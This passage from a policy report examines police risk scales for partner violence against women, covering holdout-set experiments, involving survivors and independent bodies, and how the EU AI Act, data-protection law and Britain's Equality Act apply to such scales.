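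Valdivia and colleagues point out that such experiments have an ethical limit, because the police can't leave a woman without help once they have assessed her risk as high. A holdout set stays within this limit because it withholds only the score, and an officer who thinks a woman is in danger still protects her. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be less ethical, because the resulting errors then affect everyone the score covers instead of one small group.

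The argument for a holdout set is weaker where officers predict badly on their own. The Manchester officers' predictions were barely better than chance, so if the score predicted well, women in the holdout set would lose protection, and some might be attacked because of it. A force could show officers the score anyway when it is extremely high, but it would then have no data on how those cases, which matter most, turn out when officers don't see the score.

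Randomly adding protection avoids most of this problem. The force could give some low-scored women the contact and support that normally go with a higher level, and compare them with other low-scored women. Nobody would get less than the current rules provide, and the force would learn how much violence the extra support prevents and how much violence the force had been failing to notice. But the extra support would take time that officers might otherwise spend on women with higher scores, and the force would still not learn how dangerous high-scored cases would be without protection.

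### Involving victims and independent bodies

Valdivia and colleagues suggest that the Basque police design the scale with women who have suffered this violence and with independent organisations such as Emakunde, the Basque Institute for Women. Someone who has lived with a controlling partner might have proposed different questions from the ones police commanders suggested for the original scale, or noticed that it would miss cases like María's.

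The College of Policing interviewed survivors when it designed DARA, so involving survivors in design is practical. A whole project could use the format of the workshop by Jorgensen and colleagues, in which 15 police employees, 11 community representatives and four academics discussed 13 uses of AI in policing and rated each as low, medium or unacceptable risk. Two groups rated tools that predict who will become a victim as unacceptable risk, and three rated them as medium. Those who accepted such tools wanted officers to remain accountable for the decision.

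Outsiders have their own beliefs, and they can't find a false gap in 10,000 forms through a workshop. An independent body would be more useful if it could also see the data, which Eticas could not do with VioGén. Emakunde or a similar body could commission the survey of victims, choose the low-scored cases for review and publish the results, so that the police would not be the only ones evaluating their own scale.

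### The EU's rules on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any loop that remains.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling. Police use a partner violence scale to protect the woman by estimating what the man will do, so it could fall under either entry. Article 5 bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban probably doesn't apply to such a scale because it relies mainly on reported acts.

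All of this applies only if the scale is an "AI system", which the Act defines partly as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. The introductory text to the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. A computer that adds up 20 fixed point values seems to fit that exclusion. However, one could argue that people did not define the rules entirely by themselves, because the designers got the points from statistical analysis of past cases. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines favour a narrow reading of the definition, since they leave out simple prediction systems that use basic statistical rules. The EPV-R is therefore probably outside the Act, and VioGén-2, which the ministry says does not use machine learning, may be too. A random forest trained on police records would be covered.

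This result is odd because the loop doesn't depend on the technique. Unequal questioning can distort a scale that someone works out by hand as easily as one that a computer learns.

Periodic retraining raises a similar problem. The Act associates learning after deployment with systems that change while in use. If a ministry releases a new version every few years, with weights recalculated from new cases, the system arguably doesn't "continue to learn", so the rule in Article 15(4) wouldn't apply. The law could instead treat the new version as a substantial modification that must go through the checks again. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a comparable approach to medical scores in the EU, where each update needs new approval.

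Article 10 partly closes this gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from, what the data is supposed to measure and what is missing. Developers must also look for possible biases, especially where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This describes retraining on cases that an earlier version has scored, whether or not the system learns continuously. Developers must take measures against the biases they find, but the Act doesn't specify which, so a survey of victims or a holdout set would be their own choice.

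Checking for bias by ethnic group requires sensitive personal data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment to the Act has widened the legal basis for processing data to detect certain biases.

The same amendment delayed most of the high-risk rules. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027.

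Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply come under them only if their design later changes significantly. But the 2024 text also set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, which would include the police. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment clarified which systems qualify for the extra time. Because a major revision could bring an older system under the rules sooner, a ministry could have a reason to postpone one, even if new data showed that the system's weights were wrong.

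European data-protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Valdivia and colleagues note that an authority can't avoid this restriction by what European regulators call "fabricating human involvement". An officer who accepts the automatic level in nearly every case formally makes the decision, but whether this counts as real involvement depends on whether the officer considered the case. A record of the officer's judgement from before the score appeared would help to show whether they did.

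### Britain's equality duty

The AI Act doesn't bind police forces in the United Kingdom, where rules on police AI are mostly voluntary. The government has a standard for publishing details of algorithms, but Jorgensen and colleagues found only two police records published under it as of 2025.

The Equality Act 2010 requires British police forces, when they make decisions, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality between groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it used live facial recognition, because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

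The duty applies to a simple scale, such as a paper questionnaire, as much as to machine learning. It requires forces to consider the effects on different groups but doesn't set a level of accuracy for any of them. Forces need data to consider those effects, and Turner and colleagues found that officers often don't enter the victim's ethnicity.
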